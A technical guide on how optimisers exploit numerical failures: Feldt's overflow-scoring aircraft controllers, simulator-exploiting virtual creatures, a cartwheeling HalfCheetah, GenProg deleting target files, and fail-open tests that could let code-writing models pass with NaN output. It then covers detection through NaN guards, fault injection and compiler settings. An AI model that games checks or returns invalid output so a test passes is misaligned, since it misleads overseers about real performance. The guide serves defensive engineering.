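The clearest case of selection dates from 1997, when the software researcher Robert Feldt used genetic programming to write controllers for a system that stops landing aircraft. Genetic programming starts with random programs and repeatedly scores them, then copies, mutates and combines the better ones to build the next generation. In Feldt's task, the aircraft hooks a cable, and the controller sets the braking pressure on two drums attached to the cable.

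*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes how Feldt, one of its co-authors, used an evolutionary algorithm to develop controllers for braking aircraft with a cable. Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. After finding no bug in the algorithm, Feldt began to suspect the simulator. The controllers were creating forces so large that the force calculation overflowed, and the result sometimes came out as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot, so extremely violent braking received a perfect score.

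Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, describes an experiment with the same kind of brake. Its settings may differ from those of the 1997 runs. The controller sets a new pressure for every 10 metres of cable, and the simulator, converted from C to Java, advances in steps of 62.5 milliseconds. The controller has to meet these requirements:

- stop the aircraft near a target distance, and always within 335 metres
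- keep the force in the cable at or below 360 kilonewtons
- keep the pilot's deceleration at or below 2.8 g, or 2.8 times the acceleration of gravity
- keep the force on the aircraft within its structural limit

Each violation adds a penalty, so a perfect controller scores zero. If a force is wrongly calculated as zero, the controller gets no penalty on any force limit.

The best of the 80 published controllers failed 392 of 10,000 tests, and the average controller failed about 1,300. In a doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), Feldt concluded that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. These later runs suggest how hard the task was without the exploit, which does not appear in them.

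Nor does the 1998 paper mention an overflow, so the mechanism remains open. Lehman and colleagues write that numbers too large to store "roll over to zero", but standard floating-point overflow gives infinity. There are several ways a program could still have arrived at zero:

- Whole-number arithmetic wraps around. In an unsigned 32-bit integer, 2³² becomes 0.
- The simulator divides by the quantity that overflowed, and a finite number divided by infinity is 0.
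- The force becomes NaN, and the program records the peak force with `if (force > peak) peak = force`. The comparison is false, so the peak keeps its starting value of 0.
- The program converts a NaN force to an integer, which in Java gives 0.

The score suggests that the zero probably affected the recorded force more than the motion, if the 1997 rules were similar to those of 1998. An aircraft with no force acting on it would pass the 335-metre limit within about 11 seconds, even at the lowest landing speed of 30 metres per second, and the 1998 rules would penalise it for that. The simulator's source code could settle the question, as could *An Experiment on Using Genetic Programming to Develop Multiple Diverse Software Variants*, the technical report that the 1998 paper cites for a fuller description.

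The speed of the result is easier to explain, because programs in some of the later runs could use exponentials. If d is the length of cable run out in metres, the short program exp(d × d) exceeds the 64-bit limit once d reaches 27, so it overflows by the third 10-metre reading. A random first generation could easily contain a similar program.

Selection would then spread it quickly. Feldt, in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, lists a population of 1,000 and a tournament size of 5, which means that the best of five randomly drawn programs becomes a parent. Suppose one program in 1,000 overflows and scores perfectly. If mutation and recombination are ignored, the share of programs without the flaw after n generations is

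0.999^(5ⁿ)

After five generations, that share is about 4%, and the overflowing program's copies make up the other 96%.

The same paper reports that none of 400 evolved controllers broke the cable limit, and Feldt suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough. That may be right, but a broken check would also report no violations. An engineer should test the check with a force that is clearly too large before relying on a limit that no candidate breaks.

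Feldt's case supports the claim that selection can favour solutions that exploit numerical blow-up. The evidence is first-hand, but it appeared 23 years after the event. It doesn't show that the optimiser knowingly exploited the blow-up, because genetic programming only compares scores and has no representation of the simulator's arithmetic. The collection that includes the case also can't show how often such exploits happen, since its editors chose what they call a "greatest hits" from 90 submissions.

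### Gaining energy while every value stays finite

Other well-known cases involve the same physics errors that lead to blow-up, but the retellings describe impossible motion, not overflow. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. The simulator first used a simple Euler method. According to Lehman and colleagues, some swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that integration errors built up and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Creatures selected for jumping exploited a fault in the collision code by knocking the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, which threw them into the air. Sims's web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* points to video outtakes of such "unexpected methods of cheating".

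Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computation, their simulator set its time step according to the number of cells, with longer steps for smaller bodies. The search produced robots with only a few cells. The time step was then so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a strong upward force. The energy this added made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator set the time step.

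Both are cases of selection, and these exploits are probably easier for a search to find than Feldt's overflow. A creature that gains a little energy from an error swims slightly faster and scores slightly better, so the search can improve the exploit gradually. In Feldt's case, a controller approaching overflow scores worse and worse for excessive force until the calculation fails, so the search has to jump past those low-scoring controllers.

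### The cartwheeling cheetah

The closest reinforcement-learning case comes from HalfCheetah, a MuJoCo task in which a two-legged robot has to run forward as fast as possible. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tuned the settings of PETS, an algorithm that learns a model of the robot's motion and uses it to plan actions. One of their tuning methods adds an evolutionary search on top of the learning algorithm. It trains a population of agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, slightly changing the copies' settings.

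Some agents stopped running and began to cartwheel. The top five in one experiment scored around 50,000, while agents that ran normally in another experiment ended near 10,000. The reward is mostly forward speed summed over 1,000 steps, so these scores correspond to average speeds of roughly 50 and 10 metres per second. Some of the cartwheeling agents became so fast that the simulation overflowed. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues' plain-language account of the work, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (2021), gives an example of the MuJoCo warning, for a "Nan, Inf or huge value" in an acceleration at 40.42 seconds.

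Selection clearly favoured the cartwheel, but it is much less clear that selection favoured the overflow, because the affected agents stopped training when the error occurred. The overflow looks like an accidental result of seeking higher speed. PETS plans ahead using a model of how the robot moves, but nothing in the paper suggests that this model represented the engine's failure.

How the engine handles a failure could change this result. If MuJoCo had silently reset the robot after 40 seconds at 50 metres per second, the robot would have jumped back about 2,000 metres. With a reward based on displacement and actions lasting 0.05 seconds, that jump would have subtracted about 40,000 points, nearly all of the robot's accumulated reward. If the environment had instead passed on an infinite speed as the reward, a program that ranks agents by score would have ranked the failed agent first.

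One tuning method avoided the cartwheel because it returned agents to an earlier checkpoint when their performance dropped. This replaced agents that stumbled or fell, and falling was a necessary stage in learning to cartwheel, so the agents learned a fast run instead. Whether agents exploited the flaw in the simulator therefore depended partly on the tuning method.

### Why gradient learners crash and evolutionary search may not

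An evolutionary search usually scores each candidate separately, so one NaN doesn't affect the others. If the scoring code turns the NaN into a good score, or the ranking code puts NaN first, the search copies the failed candidate. A gradient learner combines many rewards into one update of a shared network, so a single NaN can destroy the policy.

A policy with two actions shows the difference. One action breaks the simulation and the other doesn't. The policy chooses the breaking action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the only number that training adjusts. The gradient of the expected reward is

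(reward for breaking − reward for not breaking) × p(1 − p)

Suppose p starts at 1% and not breaking the simulation earns 1. The outcome depends on what the software returns for a break:

- **NaN.** A batch of 1,000 actions almost certainly contains at least one break. The first update makes θ NaN, and learning ends.
- **Infinity.** The first update makes θ infinite, so the policy always breaks the simulation. The second multiplies infinity by 1 − p, which is now zero, and θ becomes NaN. If the software rescales rewards across the batch, θ becomes NaN at the first update.
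- **10**, for example because the code clips the reward and returns its upper bound. With a step size of 0.1, p rises from 1% to 50% in about 120 updates.

Like Feldt's search, the last learner doesn't need a gradient through the simulator, because it only makes high-scoring actions more likely. A crash stops the policy from learning to repeat the failure, but replacing the NaN with an ordinary reward removes that protection.

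The two kinds of search overlap. Some evolutionary methods average their candidates, weighted by score, and a NaN score ruins that average too unless the program first converts the scores to ranks. Many gradient-based projects have an outer search that compares whole training runs. If a run crashes, its last finite score may be the highest on record, as could easily happen with a simulated cheetah that speeds up until the simulator fails. A script that saves the best score would then select that run.

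### Programs that pass because their output is invalid

A code-writing model in a loop proposes a program, receives a test result and tries again. If the test returns only pass or fail, the reward is always finite, even when the program's output is NaN. NaN therefore doesn't crash training, which it does with other gradient learners, and training can favour programs that return NaN if the test accepts them.

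The table shows how four common tests treat a program's result a, compared with a reference value b.

| Test | a = NaN, b = 2 | both NaN | both +infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if abs(a - b) > tol: fail()` | **passes** | **passes** | **passes** |
| `assert abs(a - b) <= tol` | fails | fails | fails |
| `np.allclose(a, b)` | fails | fails | **passes** |
| `np.testing.assert_allclose(a, b)` | fails | **passes** | **passes** |

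The first test is fail-open. The last test treats two NaNs as equal by default, which is useful when NaN marks missing data. But if the test inputs make both a broken program and the reference program overflow, their outputs can match.

Older program-repair tools show that weak tests can select for missing output. GenProg uses evolution to repair faulty code and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues describe an evaluation in which GenProg had to fix a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Another experiment scored programs by how much their output differed from stored target files. One candidate deleted those files, after which the scoring code gave every candidate a perfect score.

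Optimisers can also benefit from crashes. In a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one evolved player could choose extremely distant squares because its network used an exponential function for coordinates. It won many games because its opponents ran out of memory when they enlarged their boards to include those squares, and so forfeited.

These are all cases of selection, but they involve evolutionary search, and none of the outputs was NaN. They can't show how often language models pass numerical tests with non-finite output. A single such pass could result from an ordinary bug, such as an unnoticed division by zero. If the share of NaN outputs rose during training and fell after the developer fixed the test, that would be evidence of selection. Showing that a model exploited the test knowingly would require more evidence, such as a written plan to return NaN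 because the comparison will accept it.

### Judging a suspicious score

Nearly perfect results on a hard task should prompt an investigation, as they did for Feldt. The first step is to replay the episode with the same starting state and random seed, recording every physics update, because recording once per action could miss a failure that begins and ends between two observations. If the replay gives a different score, the cause may be uninitialised memory or parallel code that adds numbers in a varying order. The engineer has to find that cause before the other tests are of much use.

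The next step is to plot the energy, the largest position, velocity and force, and the reward at each update. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The plot should also agree with basic physics. In the aircraft task, the most energetic aircraft carries 88.1 megajoules. Feldt (1998), in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, gives the target distance as 275 metres, and stopping within it takes an average force of

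88,100,000 J / 275 m ≈ 320,000 N

A record that shows the aircraft at rest and a peak force of zero can't be right, even though both numbers are finite.

Recomputing the score from the recorded states with separate, fail-closed code also takes little compute. This can reveal faults in the scoring code that would remain after a change of engine.

The engineer can then halve the time step while keeping the time between actions the same. HalfCheetah would run ten updates of 0.005 seconds per action instead of five of 0.01. Small changes can send a robot with many contacts along a different path, so the comparison should use average scores over many starting states. If the averages are 10.4 at the original step, 10.2 at half and 10.1 at a quarter, they are settling near 10. If they are 52, 23 and 9, most of the original score came from the long step. In a simulator that chooses its own step,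 like Cheney's, the engineer has to override it.

A policy that scores lower at a shorter timestep may have been exploiting numerical error, or it may just be sensitive to the change. Running an ordinary policy through the same test helps distinguish the two. If normal running loses 5% of its score and the cartwheel loses 70%, the cartwheel probably depends on numerical error. Training a new policy at the shorter timestep is slower but gives stronger evidence.

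Halving the step may not expose an overflow like Feldt's, because a controller that computes exp(d × d) overflows at any step length. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers is more informative in this case because it raises the overflow limit without changing the physical model.

Changing the engine takes the most work, unless the software was built for it. *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, by Chaumont, Egli and Adami, describes a new version of Sims's system that lets users exchange physics engines "on the fly". A second engine can also be wrong, and *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, a review of work that followed Sims's, warns of deficiencies in off-the-shelf engines.

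| Change | Score from real skill | Score from integration or contact error | Score from a mishandled overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute with fail-closed code | the same | the same, unless the code checks energy | usually falls |
| Halve the time step | about the same | usually falls | may not change |
| Use 64-bit instead of 32-bit | about the same | about the same | often changes |
| Change the engine | similar | usually falls | falls if the fault was in the old engine |

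If the score came from a flaw, the engineer should fix the flaw and rerun the whole search, because the search may find another one. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model to prevent this, the next search again produced excellent scores, this time by violating a different physical law.

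## Finding non-finite values and testing the guards

A training run often crashes long after the calculation that produced the first NaN. In the Isaac Gym task with the falling cylinder, the physics produced the NaN, but the error message came from the policy network. Checks at several points in the training loop make it faster to find the source, and each one catches something that the others miss.

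### Where to put the checks

| Where the check runs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, before the simulator | NaN from the network, oversized commands | failures that start in the physics |
| State, after every physics update | the first bad value and the update it came from | silent resets, unless it also tests the clock |
| Reward, before any clipping | 0/0 computed from a valid state | failures that a bounded term has turned into a normal reward |
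| Constraint values and limits | invalid distances, a limit set to NaN | failures in variables that the constraint doesn't use |
| Gradient, before the network update | any NaN that reached the loss | its source, and rewards that are finite but wrong |

The state check takes little arithmetic. The Ant has 15 position values and 14 velocities, so 4,096 copies need about 119,000 range tests per physics update. On a GPU, copying the result to the CPU can take longer than computing it. A program can avoid most of that delay by applying the resets and counting the failures on the GPU, then copying only the counts after each batch.

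The gradient check protects the policy if everything before it fails. PyTorch's gradient-clipping function returns the length of the whole gradient, which is NaN if any part of the gradient is NaN, so one comparison covers every weight:

```
norm = clip_grad_norm_(policy.parameters(), max_norm=1.0)
if norm <= 1e6:
    optimizer.step()
else:
    skipped_updates += 1     # also runs when norm is NaN
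```

Skipping the update keeps the NaN out of the weights but throws away the whole batch. If a failed environment stays in the batch, the program will skip every later update too, and the policy will stop learning without any error message.

### Processor traps and status flags

On Linux, a C program can call `feenableexcept` to make the processor interrupt it at the instruction that overflows or creates a NaN. *Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math* (2021) gives an example program that starts with 2 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and squares it seven times. The seventh result should be 2¹²⁸, which is too large for the format. The program normally prints infinity and continues, but with the overflow trap on, it stops at that multiplication.

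A trap can also expose a fail-open check. According to Sourceware's *Infinity and NaN*, in the GNU C library manual, the comparisons `<`, `>`, `<=` and `>=` raise an exception when either side is NaN. A program that traps invalid operations can therefore stop at `0.2 > z`, before the false result keeps the episode going. This works only if the compiler preserves the exception, so it needs a test on the installed version.

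Traps are too disruptive for a long run, because they also stop library code that produces infinity or NaN on purpose. Reading the status flags after each update is gentler:

```
feclearexcept(FE_ALL_EXCEPT);
mj_step(model, data);
if (fetestexcept(FE_OVERFLOW | FE_DIVBYZERO | FE_INVALID)) inspect(data);
```

The flags can reveal an overflow even when the final result is finite, as when x/(x² + 1) comes out as 0 for a very large x. A raised flag is a reason to inspect the state, but it doesn't prove that something failed. Each processor thread has its own flags, so a simulator that uses several threads has to read them in each one.

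### Why NumPy reports the first NaN but not the next sum

NumPy uses the same flags. The function `np.seterr` controls whether NumPy ignores a raised flag, prints a warning or raises an error:

```
np.seterr(over="raise", divide="raise", invalid="raise")

w = np.array([0.0])
w / w                      # error: this division creates a NaN

v = np.array([np.nan])
v + 1                      # no error: the NaN already existed
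```

The difference comes from the two kinds of NaN in the standard. According to Intel's compiler documentation, a signaling NaN usually raises an exception when an operation uses it, and the hardware then converts it to a quiet NaN. Operations such as 0/0 produce quiet NaNs by default. Adding 1 to a quiet NaN is a valid operation that returns NaN, so the processor raises no flag and NumPy gives no warning.

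This makes `seterr` useful for reward code written in NumPy but nearly useless for failures in the physics. A simulator written in C passes NumPy an array that already contains the NaN, and later sums with that NaN raise no warning. Sums with an infinity from the simulator don't either, since infinity plus 1 is also a valid operation.

Stable-Baselines3's examples use `np.seterr(all="raise")`, which also raises an error for underflow, when a result is too close to zero to represent accurately. An exponential tracking reward underflows whenever the robot is far from its target speed, so this setting can stop a run that is working correctly. Naming only the three exceptions above avoids this.

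### PyTorch, JAX and VecCheckNan

PyTorch's anomaly detection, which `torch.autograd.set_detect_anomaly(True)` turns on, checks the gradients for NaN during the backward pass. If it finds one, it raises an error and shows the line of the forward calculation that led to it. This works well for faults in the network or the loss, but when the NaN comes from the simulator, anomaly detection can only show the first gradient that the NaN reached.

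JAX's `jax_debug_nans` option checks the output of each compiled function and, if it finds NaN, reruns the function one operation at a time to locate the source. According to the documentation, this is slow, and intentional NaNs also cause errors. A NaN that appears only in the compiled version may not recur in the rerun, in which case JAX prints a warning and continues. Because the option checks outputs, it also misses a NaN that the function has replaced or dropped, for example with `nan_to_num`.

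The matching option for infinity, `jax_debug_infs`, misses more cases because infinity often disappears before the output. The JAX documentation suggests turning compilation off or using `checkify`, which adds checks inside the compiled function. In an example from JAX's *Debugging runtime values*, a function computes the sine of infinity, and the error message includes `sin` and the line number.

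`VecCheckNan` is a wrapper that checks the data passing between a policy and a batch of environments. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_check_nan* shows that it tests actions, observations, rewards and end-of-episode flags for NaN and infinity. Its message identifies whether the value came from the policy or the environment and includes the last action or observation, which helps a developer locate the fault.

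Several details limit what it catches:

- By default it prints a warning at the first bad value and then stops checking. Setting `raise_exception=True` makes it stop the program instead.
- It doesn't look inside the `info` dictionaries, which is where Safety Gym puts its safety costs.
- Stable-Baselines3 also stores the last observation of a finished episode in `info`, because the ordinary observation already belongs to the next episode. A NaN in that last observation therefore gets past the wrapper.
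- It can't check a variable that the observation leaves out. By default, the Ant's observation omits the torso's horizontal position.

### Tracing NaN on a GPU

*Design and Evaluation of GPU-FPX* (Li, Laguna and colleagues, 2023) reports that NVIDIA's GPUs have no hardware traps for floating-point exceptions, although AMD's do. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues, 2025) adds that GPUs lack the status flags that CPUs have, so developers must write the checks by hand. The paper covers 397 numerical bugs from GitHub, of which 12.1% involved special values such as NaN. About 45% of all the bugs showed up only as wrong results, without an error message.

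Tracing tools look for non-finite values by adding a check after each floating-point instruction. *FPChecker* (2019) adds the checks when Clang compiles the program, and reports an average slowdown of 1.5 times. It needs the source code, so it can't check Nvidia's closed libraries. BinFPE and GPU-FPX work on the machine code instead. BinFPE sends every result to the CPU for checking, while GPU-FPX checks on the GPU and reports each faulty location once.

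Li and colleagues ran GPU-FPX on 151 programs. Over 60% of them slowed down by less than a factor of 10, compared with 40% under BinFPE, and GPU-FPX was on average 16 times faster than BinFPE. A tenfold slowdown would still turn a one-day training run into ten days, but checking only some calls of each GPU function can reduce it. Checking one call in 256 cut the time for a film-recommendation program from 70 minutes to 5, while BinFPE took 6 hours. In a separate test that checked one call in 64, GPU-FPX reported fewer faulty locations in 3 of 12 programs with serious exceptions, but it still flagged all 12.

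GPU-FPX also tracks NaN into comparisons, which BinFPE can't do. This matters for simulations because a fail-open fall test is a comparison that returns an ordinary "false" when its input is NaN. *FlowFPX* (2024), which describes a related set of debugging tools, warns that a NaN can disappear inside a program and still invalidate the result. Li and colleagues mention a case in which LAPACK, a standard linear-algebra library, returned a solution without NaN from an input matrix that contained it.

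The table compares the tools on three faults, assuming the faulty code runs where each tool works, such as on the CPU for traps and on an NVIDIA GPU for GPU-FPX.

| Tool | Reward code computes 0/0 | State from the simulator contains NaN | Environment clips an infinite reward to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor trap | stops at the division | stops where the simulator created it | stops where the infinity arose |
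| NumPy `seterr` | error at the division | **nothing** | error only if NumPy created the infinity |
| PyTorch anomaly detection | error in the backward pass | error in the backward pass | **nothing** |
| `jax_debug_nans` | error when the function returns | error when the function returns | **nothing** |
| `VecCheckNan` | reports a NaN reward | reports it if the observation includes it | **nothing** |
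| GPU-FPX | reports the instruction | reports the instruction | reports the instruction |

None of these tools detects a silent reset or a speed of a billion metres per second. Range tests and the clock comparison should therefore stay on throughout training, and the slower tools should be reserved for finding the cause after a failure.

### mjlab's NaN guard

Finding the faulty variable is often not enough, because the cause may lie many updates earlier. mjlab's NaN guard therefore keeps a rolling buffer of the last 100 simulation states. Before each physics step, it records positions, velocities, any actuator activations, and the poses of bodies that the program moves directly. If it detects NaN or infinity after the step, it writes the buffer and the robot model to disk. It does this only once, so that repeated failures don't fill the disk.

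The guard is off by default. The command-line flag `--enable-nan-guard True` turns it on, and `viz-nan` opens a viewer for moving through the saved states and comparing copies. mjlab keeps every copy in the buffer but saves at most five failed copies by default.

The unstable spring went from 1 metre to NaN in 59 updates in 32-bit arithmetic, so a buffer of 100 states would hold the whole blow-up. In 64-bit arithmetic it took 507 updates, so in the oldest saved state the mass would already be impossibly far away. Recording a slow blow-up from the start requires a larger `buffer_size`, or a range test that saves the buffer while the values are still plausible.

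The saved states don't include the motor commands, so to reproduce a failure exactly, the developer also has to log the actions, preferably with the random seed. mjlab advises using the guard before turning on `nan_detection`, which keeps training going by ending the failed episodes but doesn't show why they failed.

### Tracing a crash to a gripper

In *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, Frizza (2026) used the guard on a real fault. Frizza had adapted an mjlab cube-lifting task for a different robot arm, the xArm Lite6. The arm approached the cube but never lifted it, and some training runs crashed because NaN or infinity in the simulation state had corrupted the choice of actions.

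The saved states showed that the crashes happened when parts of the robot passed into each other. In an earlier project, Frizza had made the gripper's contacts very stiff because the gripper sank too far into objects. When the arm intersected itself, those stiff contacts pushed the parts apart violently.

Frizza first made self-intersection end the episode. Crashes became rarer but didn't stop. New recordings showed the gripper squeezing the cube against the robot's base until the cube shot out at high speed. The new rule couldn't prevent this because the cube isn't part of the robot. Both this and the self-intersection suggested that the stiffness was the problem.

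Softening the contacts would have brought back the problem of the gripper sinking into objects, so Frizza operated the arm by hand, without a policy, and found that it couldn't grip the cube properly. Replacing the gripper's detailed mesh with a simple box made the contacts work much better. Frizza also switched MuJoCo to a more accurate friction model and raised `impratio`, a setting that strengthens friction relative to the normal contact force. With these changes, Frizza could return the contacts to their default stiffness, and blow-ups became very rare.

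The policy still didn't learn the task, and its jittery actions made the arm vibrate. Penalising all joint movement only partly reduced the jitter. The policy succeeded after Frizza lowered the joint controllers' gains. The original reward then worked best, and Frizza's many changes to it turned out to be unnecessary. A developer who had only replaced NaN rewards with zero would have kept the faulty gripper and gone on adjusting the reward.

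The post gives no crash counts before and after each change, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. The link between stiff contacts and the crashes is still convincing because the recordings show the violent separations directly.

### How a compiler can delete a correct guard

A guard can be right in the source code and missing from the program. This C function should end the episode for NaN as well as for a fall:

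```
int episode_over(double z) {
    if (isnan(z)) return 1;
    return z < 0.2;
}
```

The option `-ffast-math` lets a compiler speed up arithmetic by assuming, among other things, that NaN and infinity never occur. Kaylor (2024) points out in *Towards Useful Fast-Math* that `isnan(z)` is then always false, so the compiler can delete the second line. The function can then return 0 for NaN, and the episode continues.

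Rewriting the test as `!(z >= 0.2)` doesn't help, because the compiler may treat it as `z < 0.2`. Kaylor explains in *Making ffp-model=fast more user friendly*, a discussion among Clang compiler developers, that equality tests in the resulting code can also report NaN as equal to every number on x86 processors.

Compiler developers regard it as correct for `isnan` to fail under `-ffast-math`. Schaeffer (2014), in *isnan fails with -ffast-math*, complained that `isnan` had worked in GCC 4.7 but not in 4.8. The reply was that the option tells the compiler there are no NaNs. Upgrading the compiler can therefore remove a guard even if nobody changes the source code or build options.

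| Compiler and option | May the compiler assume there is no NaN or infinity? |
|---|---|
| GCC or Clang, `-O2` or `-O3` alone | no |
| GCC or Clang, `-ffast-math` | yes |
| GCC, `-Ofast` | yes |
| Clang, `-ffp-model=aggressive` | yes |
| Clang, `-ffp-model=fast` | yes before a change in August 2024, no since |
| Intel's oneAPI compiler, default settings | yes |

The GCC entries follow GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*, and the Clang change comes from LLVM's *Make ffp-model=fast honor non-finite-values, introduce ffp-model=aggressive* (2024). The change makes `-ffp-model=fast` safer for guards, but Ballman (2024), reviewing it in *Introduce ffp-model=aggressive*, worried that the option would silently behave differently across releases. A project that relies on the new behavior loses its guards when built with an older Clang.

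The safest remedy is to leave these options off for the simulator, reward and constraint code. If the speed matters, a developer can keep the other optimisations and turn this one assumption off:

```
gcc   -O3 -ffast-math -fno-finite-math-only           rewards.c
clang -O3 -ffast-math -fhonor-nans -fhonor-infinities rewards.c
```

The code can also refuse to compile under the wrong settings:

```
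#if __FINITE_MATH_ONLY__
#error "This file tests for NaN. Add -fno-finite-math-only."
#endif
```

In *Should isnan be optimized out in fast-math mode?*, a developer suggests putting the NaN test in a separate file and compiling that file without fast-math. This protects the test, but calculations in the other files may still misbehave on NaN. Optimisation across files could also undo the separation. Marking just the guard with a pragma, an instruction to the compiler inside the source code, is less reliable. Kaylor notes that the instruction that computed the value is still unprotected, so the compiler may infer from it that the value isn't NaN.

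Another workaround is to read the value's bits as an integer and test whether the exponent bits are all ones, as they are in every NaN and infinity. This is harder for a compiler to recognise and remove, but the test still needs checking in the compiled program.

Clang warns about code that uses NaN or infinity under these options, but at least the first version of the warning wasn't fully reliable. In *Add warning when INF or NAN are used in a binary operation*, zeroomega (2024) reported that the warning also appeared in a project that had turned support for both values back on.

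Fast-math options can also create infinities. On NVIDIA GPUs, `--use_fast_math` replaces subnormal numbers, which are extremely close to zero, with zero. In a heart-cell simulation, Li and colleagues found that this option eliminated subnormal numbers at eight locations but produced six divisions by zero instead.

Running a program with `python -O` removes every `assert` statement, including any used as guards. A guard written as an ordinary `if` statement that raises an error still runs.

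Kaylor suggests compiling everything with fast arithmetic, then turning it off file by file until the tests pass. For a guard, this works only if the tests include NaN.

### Testing by fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately putting a bad value into a working program to see whether the guards respond. The test of an unfamiliar engine did this only for the physics, while here it covers the whole training environment, including the reward, constraint and reset.

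For each state variable in turn, the test writes NaN, plus infinity, minus infinity or 10⁹ into one copy of the environment and runs one action. The 29 state variables of the Ant give 29 × 4 = 116 cases. An undisturbed batch with the same seed and actions serves as a reference:

```
for i in range(29):
    for bad in (nan, inf, -inf, 1e9):
        env, ref = make_batch(seed=0), make_batch(seed=0)
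        run(env, actions[:100])
        run(ref, actions[:100])
        write_state(env, copy=3, variable=i, value=bad)
        out, expected = env.step(actions[100]), ref.step(actions[100])

        assert out.terminated[3] and not out.truncated[3]
        assert out.reward[3] == -10                  # the chosen penalty
        assert out.constraint[3] == "unknown"        # counts as a failure
        assert others_match(out, expected, skip=3)

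        out = env.step(actions[101])
        assert isfinite(out.obs).all() and isfinite(out.reward).all()
```

The 100 ordinary actions come first because the clock comparison can't detect a reset in the first update of an episode. The last two lines check that no NaN has carried over into the next episode.

The next table shows what happens in MuJoCo with its automatic reset on. The robot has been walking for 5 seconds at 1 metre per second. The third column describes an environment whose only guards are Gymnasium's finiteness and height tests and a constraint written as "violated if any joint speed is above 10".

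| Fault | State after one action | Without further guards | Guard that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaN or infinity in any variable | robot standing at the start, clock at 0.05 s instead of 5.05 s | continues, reward about −99, no violation | clock comparison |
| 10⁹ in the torso's x position | robot a million kilometres away | continues, reward up to 2 × 10¹⁰, no violation | range tests on state and reward |
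| 10⁹ in the torso's height | robot a million kilometres up | ends, but with an ordinary reward and no violation | range test on state |
| 10⁹ in a joint angle or any velocity | a silent reset or an impossible state | depends on the variable | clock comparison or range test |
| 10⁹ in one number of the orientation | a valid orientation | continues if the height stays in range | none after the step |

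The reward of −99 in the first row is the sum of −100 for the jump from x = 5 metres back to the start and a bonus of 1 for being healthy. Every guarded run in the first four rows should terminate with a reward of −10 and an "unknown" constraint, and the other copies should not change.

The last row needs an exception because MuJoCo rescales the four numbers of an orientation to length 1, so an orientation with one huge number can become valid. The developer can exempt these four cases or check the length before the step. For engines such as PhysX, an orientation of four zeros is worth adding, since that value produced NaN in the cylinder task.

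**The checks also need testing without the physics.** In an engine that keeps running after a NaN, a NaN in one joint's speed can spread through the whole robot within one action. A guard that looks only at torso height would then pass every NaN test, even though it ignores 28 of the 29 variables. Passing each bad state directly to the check functions, without running the simulator, exposes that gap and any objects left out of the checks. For example, a loose box adds 13 variables, and a NaN in the box may never spread to the robot.

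The comparison with the other copies must also fail closed, so `others_match` should require `abs(a - b) <= tolerance`. Otherwise it could accept a batch in which every other copy has become NaN. Two identical runs on a GPU can differ slightly because parallel sums don't always add numbers in the same order, so the tolerance should come from comparing two undisturbed runs.

Finally, the developer should remove a guard on purpose and run the tests again. If they still pass, they weren't testing that guard.

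### Acceptance checklist

A training environment is ready for a long run when all of these hold:

- Every injected fault ends the episode as a termination with the chosen penalty, apart from exceptions that the developer has written down.
- Each check function rejects NaN, both infinities and an out-of-range number without a physics step.
- A forced silent reset triggers the clock comparison.
- The safety constraint fails for a NaN distance, a NaN limit and an empty list of distances.
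- The environment rejects a NaN action before it reaches the simulator.
- After a training update on a batch with one failed copy, every network weight and running average is still finite.
- The episode after a failure starts with finite observations, stored actions and controller memory.
- The tests run on the final compiled program, with its real compiler options. For code that will control a robot, they also run on the robot's own computer, because the PX4 fault on the VOXL2 never appeared on a laptop.
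- The tests run again after every change of engine, compiler, numerical library or processor.

### Failure counts to log

One total for all failures hides their cause. These counts separate the main possibilities:

| Count | What a rise suggests |
|---|---|
| Non-finite or out-of-range states, with the first variable affected | unstable physics, or a policy that has learned to cause it |
| Silent resets | the same, in an engine that hides the failure |
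| Invalid rewards from valid states | a division by zero in the reward code |
| Invalid actions | damaged weights or a NaN left in memory |
| Steps with an "unknown" constraint | safety results that cover less of the run than they seem to |
| Skipped network updates | a failure that got past the earlier checks |
| Failures in the first few steps of an episode | an incomplete reset or a bad starting state |

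Each count should be reported per million steps, so that runs of different lengths are comparable, and shown next to the average score. If failures and scores rise together, the optimiser may be selecting for the failure, and the recorded episodes should be inspected.

A count of zero failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. If each step fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. One batch of 98,304 steps without a failure is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 30 failures per million steps, and 100 such batches lower that limit to about 0.3 per million.

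The counter can also be broken. Injecting one fault before training begins in every run tests it, since the matching count should then rise to exactly 1.
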